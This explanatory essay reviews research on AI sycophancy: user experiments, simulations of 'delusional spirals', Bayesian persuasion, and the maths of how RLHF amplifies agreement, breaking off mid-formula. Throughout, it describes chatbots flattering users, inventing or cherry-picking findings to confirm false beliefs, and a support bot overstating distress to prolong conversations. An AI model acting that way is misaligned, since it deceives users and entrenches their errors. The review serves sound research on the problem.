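*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them made their attitudes less extreme and less certain. The researchers traced those increases in extremity and certainty to a one-sided presentation of facts. Validation mainly affected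 how much people enjoyed the conversation.

If this division holds generally, a company that removes the compliments from its chatbot will make it less pleasant without making it much less misleading. Marta's chatbot could drop every kind word and still list only the painkiller's side effects. A warm tone made no difference in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, which is consistent with this. But political attitudes differ from beliefs about medicine, because a more extreme political view isn't necessarily less accurate. The study was also a preprint that hadn't been peer-reviewed when PsyPost reported on it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

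The sycophantic chatbots also made participants more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This could affect later conversations, since people with a higher opinion of their own judgment have less reason to check it.

People consistently chose the sycophantic chatbots over the disagreeable ones. They also considered the sycophantic ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This puts an accurate chatbot at a disadvantage, because a user who holds a false belief may see a correction as a sign of bias.

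Whether users trust a chatbot that agrees with them depends on how it agrees. Sun and Wang, whose research the University of Florida describes in *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, distinguish flattery from changes in the chatbot's stated opinion. According to Sun, people can often recognise excessive flattery. But when the chatbot subtly shifted its position towards theirs in a neutral tone, participants often found it more authentic. So users may be on guard against flattery, which does little to change their beliefs, and miss the shifts in opinion that change them more.

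### Losing time on a wrong idea

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied people fixing computer programs, a task with known correct answers, which opinions and quarrels rarely have. The study gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two programs each. Each program trained a model to make predictions and contained four planted mistakes. One program, for example, used data in which one category was ten times as common as the other. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and worked on one with a sycophantic chatbot and on the other with a less sycophantic one.

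Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. A separate model, given the solutions, checked the student's messages for misconceptions and passed any it found to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's ideas even then. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions. The researchers compared the two on 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 open questions that did not. On the questions with a misconception, an AI judge found the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate in 68% of comparisons and the sycophantic one in 23%. Their accuracy did not differ significantly on the open questions.

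Bo and colleagues scored the repairs on a scale where 0% meant no improvement on the faulty program and 100% meant performance as good as the fully corrected program's. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% average is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Scores varied widely between students, but each student used both chatbots, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = .003).

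The researchers also measured beliefs directly by having the students rate 12 statements about the program before and after each task, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They scored each rating as positive if it leaned toward the correct answer and negative if it leaned away, so confident mistakes lowered the score more than hesitant ones. After allowing for the students' earlier ratings, they estimated that sycophancy lowered the final score by about 22 points, though the difference depended on how heavily students normally used chatbots. Students judged about the same number of statements correctly with or without sycophancy. With so few participants, this is only suggestive, but it fits the results of the number game, in which agreement mostly affected how firmly people held their existing beliefs.

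Most students (71%) noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated them equally helpful and reliable. Participants in the larger studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues clearly preferred the agreeable chatbot. A group of 24 may be too small to reveal a modest preference. The results could also differ because of how the less agreeable chatbots behaved. Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot told people that they had treated someone badly, while Bo and colleagues' chatbot might call something a great idea before correcting it. If tact explains the difference, developers could make chatbots that correct users without losing much of the users' approval.

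The experiment probably overstates the harm to an average user. In pilot sessions, students who just asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots, because they had given the sycophantic one nothing to agree with. The researchers therefore had students write down their hypotheses first and encouraged them to start from those. The less sycophantic chatbot was also helped by hints about the solution that an ordinary chatbot would not have. The results apply best to someone like Marta, who asks the chatbot about a theory she already has.

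### Corrections that users miss

Users may not notice a tactful correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, reply when a student or a professor asks for reading material about a false statement. The researchers created the statements by filling in wrong answers to exam questions, and they worked in five languages. The models objected to the statement in some way in 65.3% of replies. But 29.4% of all replies mixed objections with approval, usually with the approval first. The average reply was 46.7 lines long, and the objection took up two or three of them.

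The researchers then tested such replies on 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of a false statement on a five-point scale, read a model's reply, and rated the statement again, repeating this for five statements. One group read replies that plainly called the statement wrong. A second read only hedged objections, for instance that a claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". A third read approval followed by a hedged objection, and a fourth read approval alone. To conceal the purpose, the researchers told participants they were evaluating study suggestions and had them pick out search terms from each reply.

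Among English and German speakers, only the plain refutations reliably improved ratings. Even after reading them, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After hedged objections, the figure was below 29% in both languages. People looking for search terms may skim the rest of an answer, but a student may do the same before an exam.

Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only approval followed by a hedged objection produced a significant improvement. The three groups do not represent all speakers of their languages, and the Chinese speakers were also more highly educated. If the groups were of equal size, each condition had only about 25 people per language, so the result could be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the bluntest correction works best everywhere.

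These findings also matter for sycophancy tests, many of which count a reply as a success if the model does not endorse the false claim. A chatbot would pass if it told Marta that her theory was thoughtful, added three paragraphs about painkillers, and said near the end that experts would usually look for other causes first. Marta might still think it had agreed with her.

### When agreeable advice makes people less sure

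The strongest evidence that sycophantic advice does not always reinforce people's leanings comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which Conlon and Schwardmann studied 1,500 people in 30 decision settings from economics and the social sciences. The model giving the advice was measurably sycophantic. It flattered people and offered a disproportionate number of considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, in both moral and non-moral decisions. The vast majority of experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted otherwise.

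One possible explanation is that people's own thinking is often more one-sided than the chatbot's. Suppose someone has thought of four reasons to accept a job and none to refuse it, and the chatbot supplies three more reasons to accept and two to refuse. Its answer favors accepting, but the two objections are the first the user has considered, and they may influence the user more than three more reasons to accept. Whether a slanted answer strengthens a belief would then depend on how slanted it is compared with the user's own thinking.

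This would reconcile the result with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which compared approval with criticism. A mildly sycophantic chatbot could leave people surer than a critical one would, but less sure than they were before they asked. It might also account for the rise in confidence in the number game, since a sequence that fits the guess contains no argument against it. Chatbots can move people away from their beliefs by arguing against those beliefs, and in other experiments they have even talked people out of conspiracy theories. Conlon and Schwardmann's result suggests that a chatbot can sometimes have the same effect when it is meant to be agreeable.

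### What one session cannot show

Most of these experiments measured people's beliefs right after a brief exchange, so they cannot show whether the change lasts. Marta might feel certain in the evening and lose confidence the next morning when she reads the leaflet in the box. The experiments also cannot show how a delusional spiral develops. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave their ratings after at most eight rounds of conversation, and the number game had only three rounds. Further agreement might have less and less effect once a person is fairly sure, or it might have more as friends and family drop out of the discussion.

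Self-reports also don't always match behaviour. People who say they would apologise don't always do it, and people who say they would return to a chatbot may forget. The messages that Cheng and colleagues collected are closer to behaviour, but writing an apology for a study is easier than delivering one. The repaired programs and the number game avoid this problem because the researchers could check the results, though neither involved a belief that mattered much to anyone. Outside the laboratory, people also choose when to consult a chatbot and when to stop, and those who keep going may differ from the average participant.

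Longer studies have begun to appear. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations, including one that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbots provided immediate emotional support, and using them changed how people approached their closest relationships. This suggests that some effects of agreement outlast a single conversation, but the finding concerns relationships. An experiment that followed a false factual belief such as Marta's over several weeks would have to measure how sure people were at each stage and whether they had asked anyone else.

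## Can a conversation go wrong even if the user reasons well?

Careless reasoning could explain part of the harm in the experiments on answers that agree with the user, since some participants may have trusted the chatbot too readily or wanted to be right. Chandra and colleagues rule this out by simulating users who make no errors of reasoning. Each user starts undecided about a true-or-false question, has no preferred answer, and revises her belief by Bayes' rule after every reply. Some still become almost certain of something false.

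### One round of conversation

Suppose the question is whether Marta's painkiller is harming her at her usual dose, and the truth is that it isn't. In the model, each round of conversation has four steps:

1. Marta states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that the painkiller is harming her, there is a 70% chance that she voices this suspicion and a 30% chance that she voices the opposite view.
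2. The chatbot privately looks up two findings. Because the painkiller is safe, each finding has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to harm. If it were harmful, the chances would be reversed.
3. The chatbot tells Marta about one of the findings.
4. Marta updates her belief.

The bots differ only in the third step. An impartial bot picks one of the two findings at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot gives whichever report would most strengthen the opinion Marta just voiced, even if it must invent the result. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic rather than impartial.

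In the basic version, Marta is "naive", meaning she assumes every reply is impartial. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if her confidence in the falsehood reaches 99% within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

### The arithmetic of a spiral

A finding of harm is 1.5 times as likely if the painkiller is harmful (3/5) as if it is safe (2/5). Each reply that points to harm multiplies Marta's odds on harm by 1.5, and each reply that points to safety divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of one kind over the other matters. If she starts from even odds, a surplus of 11 replies pointing to harm brings her to odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. A surplus of 12 brings her to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which is past the threshold.

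With an impartial bot, 40% of replies point to harm, so on average the balance moves one reply towards the truth every five rounds. The chance that replies pointing to harm ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Chandra and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their settings, as do the other calculations below unless a simulation is named as the source.

Now let the bot flatter and invent. If p is Marta's current belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply points to harm is

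0.4(1 − π) + πp

Once this exceeds one half, which happens when p is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π, the conversation tends to move her further from the truth. At π = 0.8 the tipping point is 52.5%, and a single reply pointing to harm takes her past it, to 60%. At π = 0.2 it is 90%. Below about π = 0.17 there is no tipping point, but flattery still slows her progress towards the truth and makes an unlucky run more likely. In the simulations, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial bot even at π = 0.1, and their rate reached 50% at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about the painkiller and the opinion the bot ends up reinforcing depends on chance.

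Chandra and colleagues built a control bot that replaces the flattering replies with random ones, to test whether any bot that makes things up would do as much damage. The control bot also caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering bot at every π above zero. At π = 1, about 23% of its users would pass 99% within 100 rounds, compared with half of the flattering bot's. Random errors tend to cancel out because they point both ways, but flattering errors follow the user's belief, so an early mistake makes further mistakes in the same direction more likely.

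### True findings, chosen to please

One proposed remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing anything. But a chatbot that invents nothing can still be a factual sycophant, choosing which of its two true findings to mention.

Take such a bot with π = 1. If Marta voices her suspicion, the bot can support it unless both findings point to safety, which has a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Her suspicion therefore gets support with a chance of 0.64. If she says the painkiller is probably safe, the bot mentions harm only when it has nothing else to report, which has a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. She voices the suspicion with probability p, so the chance that the reply points to harm is

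0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

This exceeds one half when p is above about 71%. Above that level, a bot that has never told her anything false tends to push her further into error. If she starts at 50%, she needs to see three more replies pointing to harm than against it to pass that level, which brings her to 77%.

Below the tipping point, the factual sycophant usually leads the user to the truth. At 50% belief in the falsehood, the formula gives 0.4, the same as the impartial bot's figure, and below 50% it gives less, so a user who already leans towards the right answer reaches it sooner with the sycophant. But in a conversation without a time limit, about 27% of users who start undecided would cross the tipping point at some stage, and more than half of those would go on to pass 99% confidence in the falsehood. That is about 15% of all users, compared with 0.8% for the impartial bot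 and half for the sycophant that can invent findings. Batista and Griffiths reached a related conclusion about a chatbot that produces examples to fit the user's guess. The factual sycophant is more constrained because it can use only real findings.

In the simulations, restricting bots to facts was only a partial remedy. Factual bots caused fewer spirals than bots that made things up, but their rate still rose with π and was significantly higher than the impartial bot's at π = 0.1.

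### A user who expects flattery

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues model an "informed" user who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not how often this bot chooses them that way. At the start she considers every value of π equally likely. After each reply she updates both her belief about the painkiller and her estimate of π. The table compares the rates of catastrophic spirals in the four combinations with the rate for an impartial bot.

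| | Bot that can invent findings | Bot that reports only true findings |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Significantly higher from π = 0.1, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Lower than with the inventing bot, but significantly above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 |
| Informed user | Significantly higher from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declining from about 0.6 | Significantly higher from π = 0.2, and rising with π |

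The informed user is most at risk from an inventing bot that flatters only some of the time. While she is undecided, an impartial bot would agree with her half the time, so it would agree ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. A bot that always flatters (π = 1) agrees every time, so she soon works out that its replies are worthless, and her belief stays near 50%. A bot that flatters 30% of the time (π = 0.3) agrees 65% of the time, which is hard to tell from luck over a short conversation. She is also right to think that most of its replies are honest, so she keeps learning from them, including the ones that are flattery.

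The factual bot is even harder to detect. Even at π = 1, it agrees with an undecided user only 74% of the time, because sometimes neither finding supports her. An inventing bot would agree that often if it flattered her in about half of its replies. This fits Chandra and colleagues' tentative explanation for why the factual bot caused more spirals than the inventing bot among informed users. Random errors are also hard to detect, because they don't depend on what the user says. At π = 0.8 and above, the control bot no longer did less harm to informed users than the inventing bot.

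Still, the informed user's risk is small. If bots vary as evenly as she assumes, then on average she is wrong about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. So if she starts at even odds, at most one conversation in 99 can take her to 99% confidence in the falsehood, averaged over all the bots she might meet. Particular bots can mislead her more often than that average, but others must then mislead her less often.

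Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and inventing bots. Among naive users, 44.5% became deluded at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1. Among informed users, fewer than 0.2% did at every π. Konigsberg ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations for each informed setting and appears to have counted only users who were still convinced at the end, so the simulation could have missed small differences, but the gap between naive and informed users is very large.

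The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title of Chandra and colleagues' paper therefore covers two different results. The large effect occurs when a user reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. A user with the right assumption can still be misled, but rarely. Chandra and colleagues reply that rare events matter at this scale, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". A warning may also protect real users less than it protects the user in the model. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose spirals the press reported, both carried on after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

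### The prosecutor and the judge

It may seem odd that an informed and rational person can be led at all. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result from economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without more evidence, the judge would acquit everyone.

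The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full outcome. The best design for the prosecutor gives a "guilty" result for all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent then test "guilty". The judge knows all this, so when she sees a "guilty" result she correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, even though she knows that only 30 of them are guilty.

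Bayes' rule requires the judge's beliefs to average out to where they started, and they do, since 60 cases at 50% and 40 cases at zero average 30%. The prosecutor gains by distributing those beliefs so that they change the judge's decisions. This means grouping the guilty defendants with as many innocent ones as the judge's threshold for convicting allows.

*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an emotional-support chatbot that wants its user to keep talking. The user would rather talk only if the chance that he is in a bad emotional state is at least x. Before any message, that chance is q, which is lower than x. The chatbot always reports a bad state when there is one. When the state is good, it can still report a bad one with a probability of up to

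q/(1 − q) × (1 − x)/x

before the user stops going along with its messages. With q = 0.3 and x = 0.5, this is again 3/7.

The comparison is imperfect because the prosecutor plans toward a goal, whereas the sycophantic bot backs whichever opinion it has just heard. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor cannot hide results, which is how the factual sycophant works. And the judge is never overconfident, since she is 50% sure of guilt in cases where 50% of defendants are guilty. Bayesian persuasion can therefore help explain why informed users are sometimes led astray, but not why half of the naive ones are.

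### How much depends on the assumptions

Chandra and colleagues say that they chose their numbers arbitrarily, from ranges that seemed plausible, and that the patterns do not depend strongly on them. The rates do depend strongly on them, so comparisons between bots are more informative than any single percentage. For example, at a threshold of 90%, a surplus of six replies would count as a spiral, and even an impartial bot would mislead up to 9% of users.

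The starting belief matters even more. An undecided user reasonably represents someone who wonders about a medicine, but Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance of that. If the simulated user starts with a 1% belief in the falsehood, she voices the true view 99% of the time, so a flattering bot nearly always supports the truth. Her chance of a catastrophic spiral is then below one in a million, whether or not the bot makes things up. The model can explain how an undecided person becomes certain of something false, but it is much less useful for explaining how someone comes to take an outlandish idea seriously.

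The reason is the assumption that people voice opinions in proportion to their beliefs, which a worried person often doesn't do. Marta might think the painkiller is probably fine and still ask about poisoning every time. If she did, the factual sycophant at π = 1 would point to harm in 64% of its replies, however small her suspicion was, and she would almost certainly become convinced over time. Users who always voice the view they think is more likely fall between these two cases. With them, the factual sycophant's tipping point drops from 71% to 50%, and the share of undecided users who eventually pass 99% rises from 15% to just over a quarter.

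The simulated user also has no source of information besides the chatbot. Suppose that after each reply Marta reads one finding picked at random from the real evidence and gives it the same weight as the chatbot's. For the factual sycophant at π = 1, the tipping point then rises from 71% to about 92%, and with two such findings per reply it disappears. With a sycophant that can invent findings, it would take five outside findings per reply to remove the tipping point. These figures assume that Marta reads the outside findings with an open mind, which someone who is already nearly certain may not do.

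Another simplification is that the chatbot has no memory and responds only to the latest opinion. Whenever Marta voices a doubt, the flatterer supports it, which gives her a way out. A real chatbot's reply also depends on its own earlier answers. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model of mutual influence to chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions. They found that the chatbot's earlier messages influenced its later ones more strongly over time than any other influence in the model. A chatbot that keeps repeating its earlier claims might keep a spiral going when the user starts to waver.

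In the model, π is the share of replies chosen to please the user regardless of the truth. Nobody knows its value for real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues put it at roughly 50–70%, citing *SycEval*, but that paper counted something different: changes of answer, most of which were to the right answer.

The headline of The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* overstates the result, because the findings come from simulations. The article itself is more careful, noting that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and that it is still unknown how often such spirals happen to real people. A yes-or-no question also leaves out how a real delusion grows new parts as the conversation goes on.

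### Replies and extensions

Other researchers have since rebuilt the model with different mathematics. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat belief as a quantity that changes continuously. Let L be the log-odds of the false view, so that zero means undecided. In the simplest case, where the user has no prior leaning either way, L changes at the rate

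dL/dt = aL − 2r sinh(L)

The first term is the feedback. Its strength, a, is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards indecision, and r measures how readily she changes her mind. When L is near zero, sinh(L) is almost equal to L, so the feedback is stronger than this pull if a is greater than 2r. The user then settles into one of two firm beliefs, and a slight initial leaning is enough to determine which. If a is less than 2r, she returns to indecision after drifting in either direction.

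In this version, strong and genuine outside evidence can bring a convinced user back. It works less well against a bot that cherry-picks facts, because the evidence the bot supplies shifts with the user's belief and adds to the feedback. The tipping point therefore isn't limited to the original set-up. But this version assumes a pull towards indecision that isn't part of Bayes' rule, and Ghosh and colleagues chose the strengths of the two terms instead of estimating them from people's behaviour.

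In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the same three researchers object that earlier models left the user alone with the chatbot. They connect simulated users in a network where neighbours' beliefs move closer together. This alone did not bring the network out of its deluded state. It recovered when a few well-connected members, the "teachers", moved steadily towards the truth and ignored everyone else. The recovery depends on the assumption that the network includes people whom neither the chatbot nor their neighbours can mislead.

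Konigsberg examines what happens when a user talks with the chatbot for 50 rounds and then spends ten rounds talking with a listener who takes her for an ordinary honest source. At π = 0.8, the listener's average belief in the truth was 9.8 percentage points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial bot. With an informed user it was 9.4 points lower, even though hardly any informed users were deluded themselves. Konigsberg concludes that wary users protect themselves but still pass the bias on to others.

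The measure does not distinguish false beliefs from missing knowledge, so that reading goes too far. An informed user who recognizes that her bot is very sycophantic stays near 50% and has little to pass on. Her listener ends up knowing less than one whose friend learned the truth from an impartial bot, and the difference counts as "contagion" even if nobody believes anything false. The informed user's caution does real harm, but most of that harm is lost information.

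In all these versions, someone sets the bot's level of sycophancy in advance. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by a researcher named Gallacher in which that level changes with the user's satisfaction. Sycophancy and satisfaction then increase each other, which speeds up the spiral, and a bot can become sycophantic even if no one made it that way.

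## Why does training on human ratings reward agreement?

A real chatbot, unlike the simulated ones, acquires its level of sycophancy in training, and the most common explanation is people's ratings. This explanation requires raters to favour agreement over correction when the user is wrong, and the evidence for that is mixed. Raters reward both agreement and accuracy, but on most questions they seem to give accuracy more weight.

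### What raters chose

Sharma and colleagues looked for a taste for agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the beliefs the user had expressed. A feature φᵢ had the value +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were about equal. The researchers then estimated a weight αᵢ for each feature, so as to predict the raters' choices:

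P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when z is zero and approaches 100% as z increases.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers held back, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Even the strongest feature raised an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more.

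Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. When an answer endorses a user's mistake, raters are more likely to prefer it because it matches the user's belief but less likely to because it is false, and we can't tell from these weights alone which effect is larger. The analysis also covered all kinds of conversations, including those where the user was right and agreement did no harm.

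Sharma and colleagues tested the conflict with 266 misconceptions, from "vaccines are dangerous" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". Each time, the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had itself been trained on both human and AI judgments. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

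These tests were demanding because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model, while the corrections gave no details. The 95% figure may therefore reflect the low value of an unexplained "no" more than any preference for falsehood.

The researchers also found that using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the chatbot began to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. So the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy and increased others, depending on how developers used it.

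Even where Claude 2's reward model helped, it often picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers to each misconception, a few of which turned out truthful anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which would pick a truthful answer whenever there was one, would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time.

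### Sycophancy before any ratings

Ratings cannot be the only cause, because some sycophancy exists before developers use them. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) made the first large measurement, using tests in which users introduced themselves as holding a view, for instance on politics or philosophy, and then asked a multiple-choice question about it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 study found large models already agreed with the user after pretraining, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it.

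Later studies disagreed about when in training sycophancy begins. In 2023, the writer nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. Yao and colleagues argue that such studies were measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models in five families, ranging from base models (after pretraining alone) to released chatbots. Most of the models were small, and the tests measured only which letter a model chose in a multiple-choice question.

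Every base model shifted its answer towards a claim included with the question, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from an unreliable stranger. Later training changed the size of these shifts but rarely their ranking by source. This fits the account of sycophancy as poor in-context updating, since a model could learn to weigh claims by their source from ordinary text, without anyone rating its answers.

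Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every further-trained version gave them up more often than its base model. This change was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the tendency to give in in one model family, Tülu 3, and increased it in another, OLMo 2.

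In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy in the newer OLMo 3 instead emerged in the preference stage, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Six other methods of learning from such pairs produced at least as much sycophancy. But the paper describes the sycophancy as passing from a "teacher" model through neutral data, so even at this stage it may not require raters who like agreement.

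Preference training can thus raise sycophancy, lower it or leave it unchanged. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when each outcome should occur.

### From a preference to a reward

Suppose many people, like Marta, blame a safe painkiller for their tiredness. Before preference training, a model agrees with this false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, they choose the one that agrees 60% of the time.

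Developers commonly turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same logistic function as before:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the user's message (or the conversation so far), y and y′ are two possible answers, and r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to message x. Solving for the difference in rewards gives the log-odds of the raters' choice, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. To keep the example simple, every endorsing answer has a reward of 0.405 and every correcting answer a reward of 0. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to all the rewards would change nothing. This difference, the reward tilt, is positive, so it favours endorsement.

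### From a reward to behaviour

Training now has to raise the reward without changing the model beyond recognition. Let π_base(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to message x, and π(y | x) the probability that the trained model does. A standard form of RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is the average of ln(π/π_base) over the trained model's answers, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β reduces the penalty for departing from the original model, so training gives more weight to the reward.

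The solution has a simple form:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), that grows with the answer's reward, r. Dividing by Z, the average weight over the original model's answers, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

At β = 1 in the example, an endorsing answer has a weight of e^0.405 = 1.5 and a correcting answer has a weight of 1. The endorsing share becomes 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and the correcting share stays at 0.7. Dividing 0.45 by their sum, 1.15, gives an endorsement rate of about 39%. At β = 3, an endorsing answer has a weight of 1.5³ = 3.375, and the rate is about 59%. If the raters had preferred the correcting answer in 60% of pairs, the same values of β would have lowered the rate.

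| Optimisation pressure (β) | Raters choose endorsement in 60% of pairs | Raters choose correction in 60% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

With enough optimization pressure, a mild preference among raters leads the model to give endorsing answers 96% of the time, even though no rater asked for that. This happens because the objective favors whichever kind of answer scores higher, even if the difference is small. These values of β don't correspond to fixed settings in real training, because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

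### What decides the direction

The example has only two levels of reward. For the general case, let A(x, y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that, for any one message,

change in endorsement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is calculated over the original model's answers. It is positive when endorsing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. If p is the original endorsement rate, m₁ the average weight of endorsing answers and m₀ that of correcting answers, the change equals

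p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

At β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1)/1.15 = 0.091, the rise from 30% to 39%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the original model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. A model that endorsed the belief only 1% of the time would endorse it just 1.5% of the time at β = 1. The paper concludes that a model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only when β is moderate. At β = 10, the same model would endorse the belief 37% of the time.

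Under weak pressure, the condition becomes simpler still. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in the endorsement rate is roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of endorsing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

The last factor is the reward tilt, and its sign alone determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. At β = 1, this approximation gives a rise of 8.5 points, close to the exact value of 9.1.

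Under strong pressure, the average reward can be a poor guide to what training will favour, because the weights e^(βr) magnify the highest rewards most. Suppose that every correcting answer about the painkiller has a reward of 0.405. Nine in ten endorsing answers have a reward of 0, and the tenth, an unusually appealing one, has a reward of 3. Endorsement then has an average reward of only 0.3, less than correction. At β = 0.1, the endorsement rate falls slightly, to 29.9%. But it rises to 45% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 3, where nearly all endorsements are of the appealing kind. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect endorsement to fall. Conversely, a few corrections with very high rewards can outweigh many endorsements that are rewarded slightly more than most corrections.

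### Which rater bias matters

In the first example, the tilt was just the log-odds of the raters' choice. When some endorsing answers are more popular than others, the relevant measure of rater bias is

B(x) = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

over all pairs of one endorsing and one correcting answer, where P is the chance that raters choose the endorsing one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, and the reward model learns their preferences perfectly, the reward tilt equals B(x).

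Endorsement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose nine of ten endorsing answers each win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so clumsy that it wins only 1%. Endorsement then wins about 54% of comparisons overall. But the tenth answer's log-odds are ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, which brings the average down to about −0.09. The reward model therefore gives endorsement a lower average reward.

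Real raters may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. Their choices can even go in circles, with answer a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a, which no single set of rewards can reproduce. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that the tilt still satisfies

tilt ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

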